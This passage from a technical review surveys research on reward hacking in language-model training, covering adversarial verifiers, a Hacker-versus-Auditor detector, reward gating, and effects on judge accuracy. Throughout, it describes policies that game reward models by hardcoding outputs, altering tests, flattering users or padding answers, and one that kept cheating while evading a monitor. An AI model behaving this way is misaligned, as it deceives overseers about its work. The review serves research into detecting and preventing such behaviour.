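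The generator and critic also had to be fairly evenly matched. After one round, the new sneaky generator beat the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding data from those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues reached the 77.7% accuracy by pairing the new generator with the original critic, which it beat 32.5% of the time.

Other methods train the two models together without deception. *RL Tango* (2025) rewards the generator for matching the answer key and, to a lesser extent, for each step the verifier approves, and rewards the verifier when its final verdict agrees with the key. With the GRPO algorithm, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when trained on the answer key alone. A verifier can therefore help even when a key exists, because the key doesn't show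 which step went wrong.

The verifier's share of the generator's training signal starts at 10% and shrinks to 0.1%, partly to prevent reward hacking, so this result is not evidence that the verifier would hold up as the only source of reward. In a smaller experiment on a word puzzle, training with a frozen, inaccurate verifier produced a worse generator than training with the answer key alone.

At first the verifier in *RL Tango* learned to reject everything, because most of the generator's early solutions were wrong. If 90% are wrong, rejecting all of them is right 90% of the time. *RL Tango* corrects this by weighting each solution by the inverse square root of the size of its group, correct or wrong, so with a 90:10 split each correct solution counts three times as much as a wrong one. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*,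 expected a similar problem in a search system whose answering model may decline to answer if the retrieved evidence looks insufficient. They added irrelevant documents to sufficient evidence so that the model would learn to accept it anyway.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) comes closest to a direct test of reward hacking. The policy's reward comes entirely from a reward model that is given the reference answer. After each policy update, the reward model trains on new pairs of answers. The preferred answer in each pair is one of the policy's own that a rule-based checker has matched to the reference answer. To make the rejected answer, another model alters the preferred one so that it reaches a wrong result, and the checker confirms that it is wrong.

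Training still uses a reward model because the rule-based checker rejects many correct answers. On a test set, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers. It missed the rest mostly because of unusual formatting. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
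| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated during training | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The 38.9% is the paper's figure, although the five scores listed for that model average only 29.2%. Either way, the policy hacked the frozen reward model, whose rewards jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps. When the reward model was updated, rewards stayed around 0.5. Its accuracy on a fixed test set stayed within about half a point of 89.7% during those updates, so this is another case in which test-set accuracy didn't show how easy a judge was to hack.

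However, the updates never use the policy's own deceptive answers as rejected examples, and the model that writes the wrong answers isn't rewarded for fooling anyone. The experiment therefore shows the value of updating a reward model as the policy changes, but not of training it on deception. The advantage over the rule-based checker is only about half a point.

### Mistakes that a verifier's own verdicts cause

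A verifier that guides a generator affects which solutions it must judge next. Balcan and colleagues show why this can make a fixed set of examples inadequate, even if an expert has labelled every one.

A false rejection can seem harmless but lead to a false acceptance. Suppose developers train a new verifier to imitate an expert verifier, using recordings of the expert working with a generator. In the recordings, the expert accepts "Shawna is 9" and the solution continues. The new verifier mistakenly rejects that step, so the generator tries another approach and writes, falsely, that the father is five times as old as Aliya. The recordings contain no examples of this approach because the expert accepted the original step, so the new verifier may accept the false one.

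They prove that with the same number of examples, imitation can produce a higher rate of false acceptances than training on the situations that the verifier's own verdicts create. The ratio between the two rates can grow in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of verdicts a class of verifiers can produce. The proof uses a generator designed to make imitation fail, so it shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common. It also assumes that some verifier in the class is perfect. The generator reacts to feedback but isn't trained on it, so a policy trained with reinforcement learning would presumably drift further from the recordings.

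The experiments support this only partly. In the word puzzle from *RL Tango*, a verifier that trained against a frozen generator soon stopped improving. But in *SPC*, the critic learned more from attacks on an older version of itself than from attacks on its current version. A verifier's own mistakes are useful for training only if there are enough of them, and the current critic was making few.

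### Questions without an answer key

When an answer key exists, developers can train the policy on it directly, as the baselines in these papers do. A judge can still add feedback on individual steps, recognise correct answers in unusual formats, or encourage readable solutions. But a judge trained this way is mainly useful for preventing reward hacking if its skill carries over to questions that have no key.

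Kirchner and colleagues hoped for this kind of transfer but trained and tested on a single set of school arithmetic problems. They did observe transfer from small verifiers to people. In later rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately, although the second result comes from a pilot study whose design flaws the researchers acknowledge.

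The DeltaBench results show some transfer from short reasoning to long, but the critic caught fewer errors on that benchmark after the game than before it. *RL Tango* reports that the generator's average accuracy outside mathematics, on logic, code, common sense and tables, rose from 57.6% to 61.1%, but this doesn't show whether the verifier could judge answers in those fields. The reward model that Hong and colleagues trained can't judge answers to questions that lack a reference answer, because it needs one as input.

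A trained judge would also have to beat one with no special training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions in discussions of up to twelve rounds with an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 6.1% of the time. When the prompt also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1%. But Sonnet was only following a prompt, and a model trained against Haiku might do much better.

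None of these papers ran a direct test, which would involve training a verifier on mathematics, using it to reward a policy in another field while hiding that field's answer key, and then marking the policy's answers with the key.

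## Can a separate detector learn to recognise reward hacking?

Without an answer key, developers need another way to tell a deceptive answer from a good one with the same score. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues look for the difference in the reward model's internal activations. They adversarially train a detector to read these activations, leaving the reward model unchanged. The detector then reduces the reward for answers that look like exploits.

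A separate detector could work because a score discards most of what the reward model has computed. The detector reads 4,096 activations for each answer, which a reward model usually combines into a score with a weighted sum. If there were only two activations, each with a weight of 1, answers with activations (2, 1) and (0, 3) would both score 3, but a detector could still tell them apart.

### The Hacker and the Auditor

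Beigi and colleagues call their attacker the Hacker and their detector the Auditor. The Hacker is a language model that starts from the same weights as the policy. The Auditor is a small neural network, with 25 to 50 million parameters, that takes an answer's activations $h$ and outputs $A(h)$, an estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. The Hacker learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A^*(h_{x,y})\big] - \beta_H\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(H \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

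where $R$ is the frozen reward model's score, $A^*$ is a slowly changing copy of the Auditor, and $H$ is the Hacker. The last term is the usual KL penalty. The logarithm is zero if the Auditor is certain that an answer is genuine, and it falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. With $\lambda_A$ at 0.5, the value used in the paper, a probability of 0.89 costs the Hacker 0.06, a probability of 0.21 costs 0.78, and a probability of 0.01 costs 2.3.

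The Hacker, like any attacker rewarded for high scores, can also earn them by giving a good answer. The yield of verified exploits was 0.71 with this objective, and 0.44 when the researchers trained the Hacker on the reward they later give the policy. They suggest that the second reward led the Hacker to give more ordinary good answers. The first reward can also produce such answers, though less often, so the Hacker's answers still need filtering before the Auditor learns from them.

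The Auditor's main loss is the standard one for a classifier with two classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\log A(h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[\log(1 - A(h))\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}^+$ contains genuine answers and $\mathcal{D}^-$ contains exploits. Beigi and colleagues add a contrastive loss, with a weight of 0.1, that pulls answers with the same label together inside the Auditor and pushes the others apart:

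$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Con}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\,\sim\, i} \ln \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the Auditor's internal representation of answer $i$, scaled to length 1. The index $j$ runs over the $n_i$ other answers in the batch with the same label, $k$ runs over all the other answers, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss favours close neighbours.

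They tested the method on sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy), needlessly long answers, and code gaming, in which a model hardcodes the expected outputs or alters the tests. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the Auditor scores a randomly chosen genuine answer higher than a randomly chosen exploit. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.82 with both losses and 0.76 without the contrastive loss.

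### Choosing the bad examples

The genuine examples are the preferred answers from the reward model's preference data, which the researchers also check against a measure of quality for each task. The bad examples are Hacker answers chosen by a formula. Suppose a prompt has a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and the Hacker writes $y_h$. The step from the rejected answer's activations to the preferred answer's gives a local preference direction, $u_x$:

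$$u_x = \frac{h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}}{\|h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\|}, \qquad C = \frac{u_x^\top (h_{y_h}-h_{y_l})}{\|h_{y_h}-h_{y_l}\|}$$

$C$ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the step from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred answer does, and 0 if it differs in an unrelated way. The other ingredient is excess reward, which measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, in units of the gap between the original pair:

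$$G = \max\left(0,\; \frac{R(y_h)-R(y_w)}{|R(y_w)-R(y_l)|}\right), \qquad S = (1-C)\,G$$

(The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero.) An answer becomes a bad example if $S$ is high enough.

In the train example, "95 minutes" scores 2 and "about two hours" scores 1. The decimal answer scores 3, so its excess reward is 1. If its activations lie at 60 degrees to the preference direction, $C$ is 0.5 and $S$ is 0.5. A clearer explanation of the correct answer might also score 3 but have activations at only 15 degrees, which gives an $S$ of 0.03. The formula would select the decimal answer and leave out the clearer explanation.

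The formula builds on *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which looked for patterns in the activation differences between preferred and rejected answers across 550,000 pairs. For one small reward model, the direction in which those differences varied most was about as accurate on RewardBench as an ordinary trained score (73.5% against 73.3%). Another direction correctly predicted preferences about humour 96% of the time, against 69% for the trained score.

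These results support the idea that such differences carry information about preferences, but they also suggest a weakness in $S$. Luo and colleagues averaged over many pairs and found many separate directions, but a direction taken from a single pair captures only what made one answer better than the other. For example, the preferred answer might have been better because it was more accurate. If the Hacker's answer is equally accurate but also funnier, it may depart from the local direction and outscore the preferred answer for a good reason, yet still be labelled an exploit.

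### Why the game goes in circles

Training two models against each other often fails to settle. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, show why with a generative adversarial network that has one parameter per player. The real data is always the number 0, the generator always outputs $\theta$, and the discriminator multiplies its input by $\psi$. With very small steps, training changes them at the rates

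$$\dot\theta = -f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

where $f$ is the function that defines the loss. Multiplying the first equation by $\theta$, the second by $\psi$, and adding them gives zero, so $\theta^2+\psi^2$ never changes. The players circle the solution at (0, 0) forever. If both take steps of finite size at the same time, they spiral outwards, whatever the learning rate.

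$\theta$ could be how far the Hacker's answers exceed normal length, and $\psi$ how strongly the Auditor penalises length. While the answers are longer than normal, the penalty grows and the Hacker shortens them. The penalty peaks just as they reach normal length, so the Hacker overshoots and writes very short answers. The Auditor then learns to penalise short answers, and the Hacker returns to long ones.

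*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) rewards a language model when a critic mistakes its answer for an expert's. The model learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks, and the critic would stop detecting an old trick while learning to catch a new one.

Beigi and colleagues use three remedies, one of which controls when the Auditor trains. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor gets one update for every five of the Hacker's. After that, it updates only when the average probability it gives to recent Hacker answers is above 0.5, which means the Hacker is evading detection. Without the initial 200 steps, the average AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.77. An Auditor that caught everything would give the Hacker little indication of which answers came closer to succeeding. SPC's critic had a similar problem when its opponent rarely won.

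Another remedy is a replay buffer of up to 1,000 past attacks, which the Auditor trains on alongside new ones. An attack enters the buffer only if $S$ is high and the Auditor still misses it. When the buffer is full, the attacks that the Auditor now catches easily are removed first. A buffer of 250 attacks gave an AUC of 0.77, and doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 made no difference. Cai and colleagues instead keep every past answer and draw half of the critic's examples from them. Their method uses more storage, but it doesn't discard old tricks that a detector might later forget. Even so, the rewards in their poetry task kept oscillating, although training on mathematics was stable.

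The last remedy is the slowly changing copy of the Auditor in the Hacker's objective. After each update, the copy keeps 99.5% of its old weights and takes 0.5% from the current Auditor:

$$\xi^* \leftarrow 0.995\,\xi^* + 0.005\,\xi$$

If the Auditor changed suddenly and then stayed the same, the copy would need about 140 updates to move halfway to the new weights. The Hacker therefore can't gain much from a weakness that lasts only a few steps.

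In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) changed the game by penalising both players for drifting from their starting models and rewarding both for keeping their outputs varied. They also use an optimiser that takes the previous gradient into account, which counteracts the rotation. They prove that play converges to a single equilibrium under these conditions, but the proof concerns ideal strategies, not the weights of a neural network, and they do not claim that their training finds the equilibrium. Both teams replay past attacks, although only this one has a convergence proof.

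### The reward gate

Once the game is over, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a policy on

$$R_{\mathrm{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\cdot A(h_{x,y})^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how severely the gate treats suspicious answers. In a test set of high-scoring answers, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine ones and 0.89 for exploits, so the policy had almost no reason to prefer being genuine. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma$ at 2, these become

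$$0.91 \times 0.89^2 \approx 0.72, \qquad 0.89 \times 0.21^2 \approx 0.04$$

The genuine answer now receives about 18 times as much reward as the exploit. With $\gamma$ at 1, the rewards would be 0.81 and 0.19, and with $\gamma$ at 3, 0.64 and 0.01. An exponent of 2 worked best for sycophancy and length, and 3 for code gaming. With higher exponents, the gate reduced the reward for genuine answers too much.

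When the researchers applied the gate to individual answers, genuine ones kept 79–82% of their reward on average and exploits kept 5–7%. The gate mostly preserved the order of the genuine answers, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.75 between the scores before and after. Among exploits the correlation was between −0.04 and −0.25, so those that scored highest before the gate no longer tended to receive the most reward after it.

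The gate's effect depends on where the reward model's scale has its zero. Adding a constant to every score wouldn't alter a ranking, but it would change how much reward the gate removes. Negative scores are a worse problem because the gate would raise them. A suspicious answer with a score of −2 would rise to −0.09 if the Auditor gave it 0.21. Developers therefore need to put the scores on a positive scale before applying the gate.

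### Detection, and the GPT-4 comparison

The averages in the gate example come from a test with 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with a reward above 0.85. GPT-4 judged the same answers from their text alone.

| Detection method | Average for exploits | Average for genuine answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model's score | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
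| Auditor | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The reward model's gap is small because the researchers chose answers with similar scores. The Auditor's larger gap is evidence that the activations contain information about exploits that is missing from the score. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) studied reward models for step-by-step reasoning and similarly found internal features whose activity differed between reward-hacking steps and normal ones. It corrects the reward models' scores instead of training a detector.

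The Auditor can still make many individual mistakes even when the averages differ. Its AUC was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code gaming, so it put 16–21% of random pairs in the wrong order. The paper also reports error rates of 4–9%, which would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on each task, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same test answers.

GPT-4 is also a weak comparison now. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 5,021 prompts and responses from six datasets, without training them or showing them any activations. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash reached an AUC of 0.96. But results varied a lot by model and source. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35% of clean responses, and the four strongest models with full results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long records of tool use than on other material. The data differ from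 those in the Auditor's test, so the AUCs aren't directly comparable, but a current text-based detector would probably do much better than GPT-4 did.

### Is the definition of an exploit circular?

The Auditor learns what an exploit is partly from the geometry of the reward model it is supposed to check, so it could score well just by learning the preference direction used to choose its examples. Beigi and colleagues tested for this by training Auditors on examples chosen in other ways. They also built a misleading test set in which genuine answers departed from the preference direction and verified exploits followed it.

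| How the bad examples were chosen | Average AUC | Average AUC, misleading test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.58 | – |
| No Auditor, preference direction used directly | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Full formula, with directions shuffled | 0.66 | – |
| Departure from the direction only | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| All Hacker answers, unfiltered | 0.74 | – |
| Excess reward only | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Verified by a task-specific measure | 0.80 | – |
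| Full formula | 0.82 | 0.79 |

These results largely rule out the simplest version of the objection. The preference direction does worse than chance on the misleading test, while the full Auditor's performance drops by only 0.03. The Auditor trained on excess reward alone drops by 0.04 even though it never used the direction, so the misleading set may just be slightly harder. The direction also contributes little, since leaving it out lowers performance by only 0.04. Using the direction alone as a filter works worse than using no filter.

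A broader circularity remains because excess reward also comes from the reward model. An exploit that follows the preference direction has an $S$ near zero however high its score, so it never becomes a bad example for the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that such exploits, and faults in the preference data itself, may need other remedies. For instance, if people preferred confident answers when they compared pairs, false confidence could lie along the preference direction.

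The Auditor might also learn to recognise who wrote an answer, because its genuine examples come from the preference data and its bad examples come from the Hacker, as in a generative adversarial network. Treating every Hacker answer as an exploit, which amounts to labelling by author, was enough for an AUC of 0.74. The 500 genuine answers in the comparison with GPT-4 also came from the preference data. During policy training, the Auditor has to separate good and bad answers by the same model, which is probably harder. The paper's plots of high-scoring answers are weak evidence that it can do this for code gaming, because they show 303 exploits and only 2 genuine answers.

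### Transfer between kinds of hacking

An Auditor trained on sycophancy also worked on length, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between code gaming and either of these tasks was weaker, with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62. The researchers found that code exploits form a separate cluster in the reward model's activations, so a boundary learned from conversation doesn't fit them.

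Hacking transferred more readily than detection did. Training the Hacker on code gaming alone raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. A policy that learns to cheat on code could therefore become more sycophantic while an Auditor trained only on code fails to detect the change. Training the Auditor on all the expected kinds of hacking helps, but developers must know those kinds in advance, as they must when they write rules.

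### Detectors that read something else

The Auditor needs the reward model's activations. Developers who train their own reward model have them, but those who pay for a judge through an API usually don't. A detector that works from text doesn't need activations. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such detector, an AI agent that is given only the prompts, answers, rubrics and visible scores from a training run. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut the policy may be using, checks it against the data, and estimates when the hacking began.

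Other detectors read the activations of the model that writes the answer. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its detector on two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions, so the detector may again learn to recognise which version wrote the answer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid that risk in *HACKTRACE* by labelling what a single coding model did. They had GPT-5.4 look for shortcuts such as altered tests, then measured how well the detector separated honest from dishonest attempts at the same problem. Its AUC was 0.987 from activations alone, 0.985 from simple features of the finished files alone, and 0.997 from both.

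Jiang and colleagues also found that a detector needs examples of failed attempts at cheating. When they trained activation-based detectors only on successful exploits, AUCs for recognising attempts were between 0.13 and 0.65 on problems with editable tests. Training on all attempts raised them to at least 0.96. The Auditor's formula also misses failed attacks, because excess reward is zero for any attack that doesn't outscore the preferred answer. Failed attacks earn less reward, so missing them does less immediate harm, but a policy can later improve them.

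Using a detector in the reward gives the policy an incentive to evade it, whatever the detector reads. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that a reward combined with a monitor is just another imperfect reward for the policy to maximise. Jiang and colleagues saw this when they penalised the policy for answers flagged by a detector based on word frequencies. The detector's AUC on the policy's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 within 240 steps. The policy was still cheating, but it had largely stopped writing comments in its code. Their activation-based detector, which was not used in the penalty, still caught 96% of the shortcuts.

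Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor during policy training because they expect an ordinary policy to be less adversarial than the Hacker, which was trained specifically to evade the Auditor. This argument is reasonable for the tricks the Hacker found. But a policy rewarded through the gate is also under pressure to evade the Auditor, and a frozen Auditor can't learn from new tricks the policy discovers.

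## What does adversarial training do to accuracy on ordinary answers?

In the published comparisons, retraining a judge on deceptive answers usually changes its accuracy on ordinary answers by less than two points, and accuracy rises about as often as it falls. Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest loss was in a judge that was trained on too few attacks and began to reject one correct answer in six.

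Results from image classifiers gave developers reason to expect a larger loss of accuracy. When Mądry and colleagues trained their larger CIFAR10 network adversarially, its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from about 95% to 87%. Results for language models were more mixed. Tamber and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on perturbed embeddings improved ordinary performance, and other work in which it made chat models more robust but less capable. Most methods for judges only add a limited set of bad answers or penalise a sample of edits, instead of guarding against every small change, so their smaller loss of accuracy may partly reflect a weaker defence.

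### Scores before and after

| Judge and training | Test on ordinary answers | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, Adv-RM | RewardBench | 83.29% | 83.99% |
| Llama 3B, combined edits | Average of RewardBench 2 and PPE | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 8B, combined edits | Average of RewardBench 2 and PPE | 66.9% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B, REFORM | Anthropic HH | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| Mistral 7B, REFORM | BeaverTails | 68.75% | 67.01% |
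| Master-RM-7B, truncated answers | VerifyBench | 95.00% | 94.45% |
| Master-RM-7B, truncated answers | VerifyBench-Hard | 82.50% | 84.40% |
| Master-RM-7B, truncated answers | Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge, new phrases, types balanced | Correct answers accepted | 98.5% | 100% |
| Multi-sub RM, new phrases | Correct answers accepted | 99.25% | 99.92% |
| Qwen3-30B, new phrases | Correct answers accepted | 99.92% | 99.92% |

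PPE is a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The "before" figures for Master-RM come from Multi-sub RM, which has the same starting model and ordinary training data.

The table leaves out verifiers trained against an answer key because catching wrong solutions is both their ordinary task and their adversarial one. For example, SPC's critic became more accurate on human-marked solutions.

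Adv-RM's gain of 0.7 points is weak evidence of an improvement. Bukharin and colleagues tested each reward model every ten steps during training and used the RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint to keep, so RewardBench was not a held-out test. If ten equally good checkpoints had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score would be about 0.8 points too high on average. The researchers presumably chose the ordinary model the same way, which would inflate both scores by similar amounts, but the remaining noise could still account for the difference.

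The overall score is an unweighted average of four categories. Chat fell from 97.21% to 96.09% and Safety from 85.41% to 85.14%, while Reasoning rose from 89.38% to 90.70% and Chat-Hard from 61.18% to 64.04%. Without Chat-Hard, the average would barely have moved. The Chat-Hard gain amounts to 13 more correct pairs out of 456.

REFORM's accuracy losses are also small in absolute terms. Pathmanathan and Huang tested on 512 examples from each dataset, so the retrained model got about three more wrong on Anthropic HH and nine more wrong on BeaverTails. If the old and new models disagreed on 60 of the BeaverTails examples, chance would often produce a difference of eight. A real loss of one or two points is possible, but the test is too small to establish it.

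Master-RM was tested on larger samples. It misjudged 11 more answers than Multi-sub RM out of 2,000 on VerifyBench, and 19 fewer out of 1,000 on VerifyBench-Hard. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether 20,000 extra examples labelled NO would make the verifier too negative. On VerifyBench-Hard, macro F1, which gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, also rose from 78.42% to 80.98%, so Master-RM didn't improve just by rejecting more answers. The comparison with people covers 500 answers, which the researchers marked themselves.

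Li and colleagues' figures for their retrained judges are the least informative. The correct answers used to test the judges were reference answers with untidy text in front, the same format that the judges had seen labelled YES in training. A judge could learn to recognise this format and still reject a full solution written by a policy. The paper also gives two baselines for Omni-Judge, 98.5% and 100%, and the gap between them is as large as the apparent improvement.

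### How accuracy can fall

Wrong labels are the most direct cause of lost accuracy on ordinary answers, because they teach the judge to mark down good answers. We estimated earlier that one pair ranked in the wrong order affects training about as much as forty easy pairs. At that rate, 50 reversed labels among 1,000 attacks would initially affect training as much as 2,000 easy ordinary pairs.

Training on too many similar attacks can also do harm. In a simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 pairs lowered the quality of the policy trained on the reward model. They did not measure the reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers, so the damage might not show up on a benchmark.

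The limit of 1,000 is probably specific to Adv-RM. REFORM's training set for Anthropic HH grew by a tenth, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and Zhao and colleagues made truncated answers a ninth of their training data. Neither addition greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary answers.

Another possible cause is too strong a penalty. Tamber and colleagues varied the strength of each training method, which makes theirs the best evidence on this point. The results for character and word edits on the 3-billion-parameter reward model were:

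| Weight of the penalty | Attack success rate | Loss on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.3% | 0.184 | 63.3% |
| 1/128 | 87.3% | 0.176 | 62.7% |
| 1/2 | 67.0% | 0.174 | 63.0% |
| 32 | 29.7% | 0.182 | 63.6% |

The strongest penalty produced the highest accuracy, whereas it should have produced the lowest if robustness reduced accuracy. With the weakest penalty, accuracy fell by 0.6 points even though the attack success rate barely changed. Any small change to training therefore seems able to shift accuracy by about half a point. Across all 17 adversarially trained versions of this model, accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 64.3%. Eleven versions scored below the ordinary model, four scored above it and two scored the same.

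Unlike accuracy, the loss depends on the size of the gap between the two scores in each pair. A pair in the wrong order by 4 points has a loss of 4.02, and one in the wrong order by 1 point has a loss of 1.31, but each counts as one error when measuring accuracy. A judge can therefore lower its loss by narrowing the gaps in the pairs it gets wrong, without getting any more pairs right. This may be why the combined method lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's loss from 0.184 to 0.177 while its accuracy fell slightly.

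A heavy penalty can raise a judge's loss without lowering its accuracy. If a judge halves all its scores, it ranks every pair as before, and the squared penalty for edits that raise a score falls to a quarter. But the loss on a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 2 rises from 0.13 to 0.31, because the gap is now 1. Shrinking scores could explain why the strongest penalty led to a higher loss than the medium one but no lower accuracy, though Tamber and colleagues did not test this.

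The lower losses should also be discounted somewhat, because they partly result from how the training strengths were selected. Each method's medium strength was chosen because it minimised this loss, and the low and high strengths were meant to keep it below the loss of ordinary training. The 8-billion-parameter model is a fairer test, because it reused settings tuned on the smaller one. At medium strength, its loss fell from 0.157 to 0.154 and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points. At high strength, its loss rose from 0.157 to 0.158 and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points.

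An average can also hide a large loss on one dataset. In one of the paper's search models, the strongest embedding perturbation raised the average quality of search results from 57.0 to 57.3 on a 100-point scale, but lowered it from 51.6 to 42.5 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

### How accuracy can rise

Ordinary training can teach a judge shortcuts, such as treating numbered steps as a sign of quality. A shortcut helps on easy pairs, where the better answer also looks better, but misleads the judge on hard ones. Deceptive answers look good but aren't, so a judge trained on them may stop using the shortcut. It might then lose a little accuracy on easy pairs and gain accuracy on hard ones.

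Two of the methods lost a little accuracy on an easier test set and gained some on a harder one. Adv-RM lost 1.1 points on Chat and gained 2.9 on Chat-Hard, which contains trick questions and pairs of answers with subtle differences. Master-RM lost 0.6 points on VerifyBench and gained 1.9 on VerifyBench-Hard. Each difference is small, but coincidence is somewhat less likely because the two methods train different kinds of judge on different kinds of bad answer.

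Training on inserted sentences may work in a similar way. A judge that gives no credit for irrelevant sentences may also give less credit for padding in ordinary answers. At the highest strength, this training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 65.3% to 67.3%, the largest gain in the sweep. Chance probably contributed to that gain, because it was the best result among many versions.

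### False rejections

A single accuracy score can hide a change in the kind of mistake a judge makes. The version of Omni-Judge that Li and colleagues retrained on only five phrases had the lowest false acceptance rate, 1.3%, but it accepted only 83.5% of correct answers. The version retrained on ten phrases accepted all the correct answers and had a false acceptance rate of 4.0%. Anyone comparing only false acceptance rates would have picked the five-phrase version, which was the worse judge. Li and colleagues ran the training once for each number of phrases and don't explain why using five led to so many rejections.

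REFORM adds good answers that the judge had scored too low, so part of its training works directly against false rejection. Most of the other methods add only bad answers or penalise only increases in score.

Detectors have the same problem, and its severity depends on how common exploits are. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, the Auditor's two error rates on code gaming are 5.6% and 5.2%. Suppose it wrongly flags 5.5% of good answers and misses 5.5% of exploits, and a policy writes 10,000 answers:

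| | 1% are exploits | 42% are exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploits | 100 | 4,200 |
| Exploits flagged | 95 | 3,969 |
| Good answers flagged | 545 | 319 |
| Share of flagged answers that are exploits | 15% | 93% |

If a share $p$ of the answers are exploits and both error rates are $e$, the share of flagged answers that are exploits is

$$\frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e) + (1-p)e}$$

Half the flags are wrong when $p = e$, and most are wrong when exploits are rarer than the detector's errors. The 42% comes from the same paper and is the share of a code policy's answers that had drifted into the suspicious region late in training. The 1% is a guess at that share early in training.

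The paper reports the two rates as false positives and false negatives but doesn't define the positive class alongside them. In training the Auditor, Beigi and colleagues treat genuine answers as positive, so a false positive would be an exploit that gets through. Many readers would instead take it to mean a good answer flagged as an exploit. For code gaming, the choice hardly matters because the results are within a point of 15% and 93% under either reading.

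The mismatch noted earlier between these error rates and the Auditor's AUC is a larger source of uncertainty. If the Auditor's outputs for good answers and exploits followed two bell curves of equal width, its AUC of 0.84 for code gaming would imply that it wrongly flags about 24% of good answers and misses about 24% of exploits. Only 3% of flagged answers would then be exploits in the first case, and 70% in the second.

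Early in training, then, a gate based on this detector would reduce the reward for nearly six good answers for every exploit it caught. If the gate works, exploits stay rare, so most of its flags stay wrong. As with false acceptances, scattered errors do less harm than errors that share a pattern. For instance, a detector that flags every solution that checks its result would train the policy to stop checking.

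### Answers from newer models

Ordinary answers also change over time, as developers replace the models that write them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects judges with no adversarial training in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They divided nine models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems on a single attempt, and a stronger group, which solved 42–50%. They then trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair by the same model, and gave credit only when a judge picked it in both orders.

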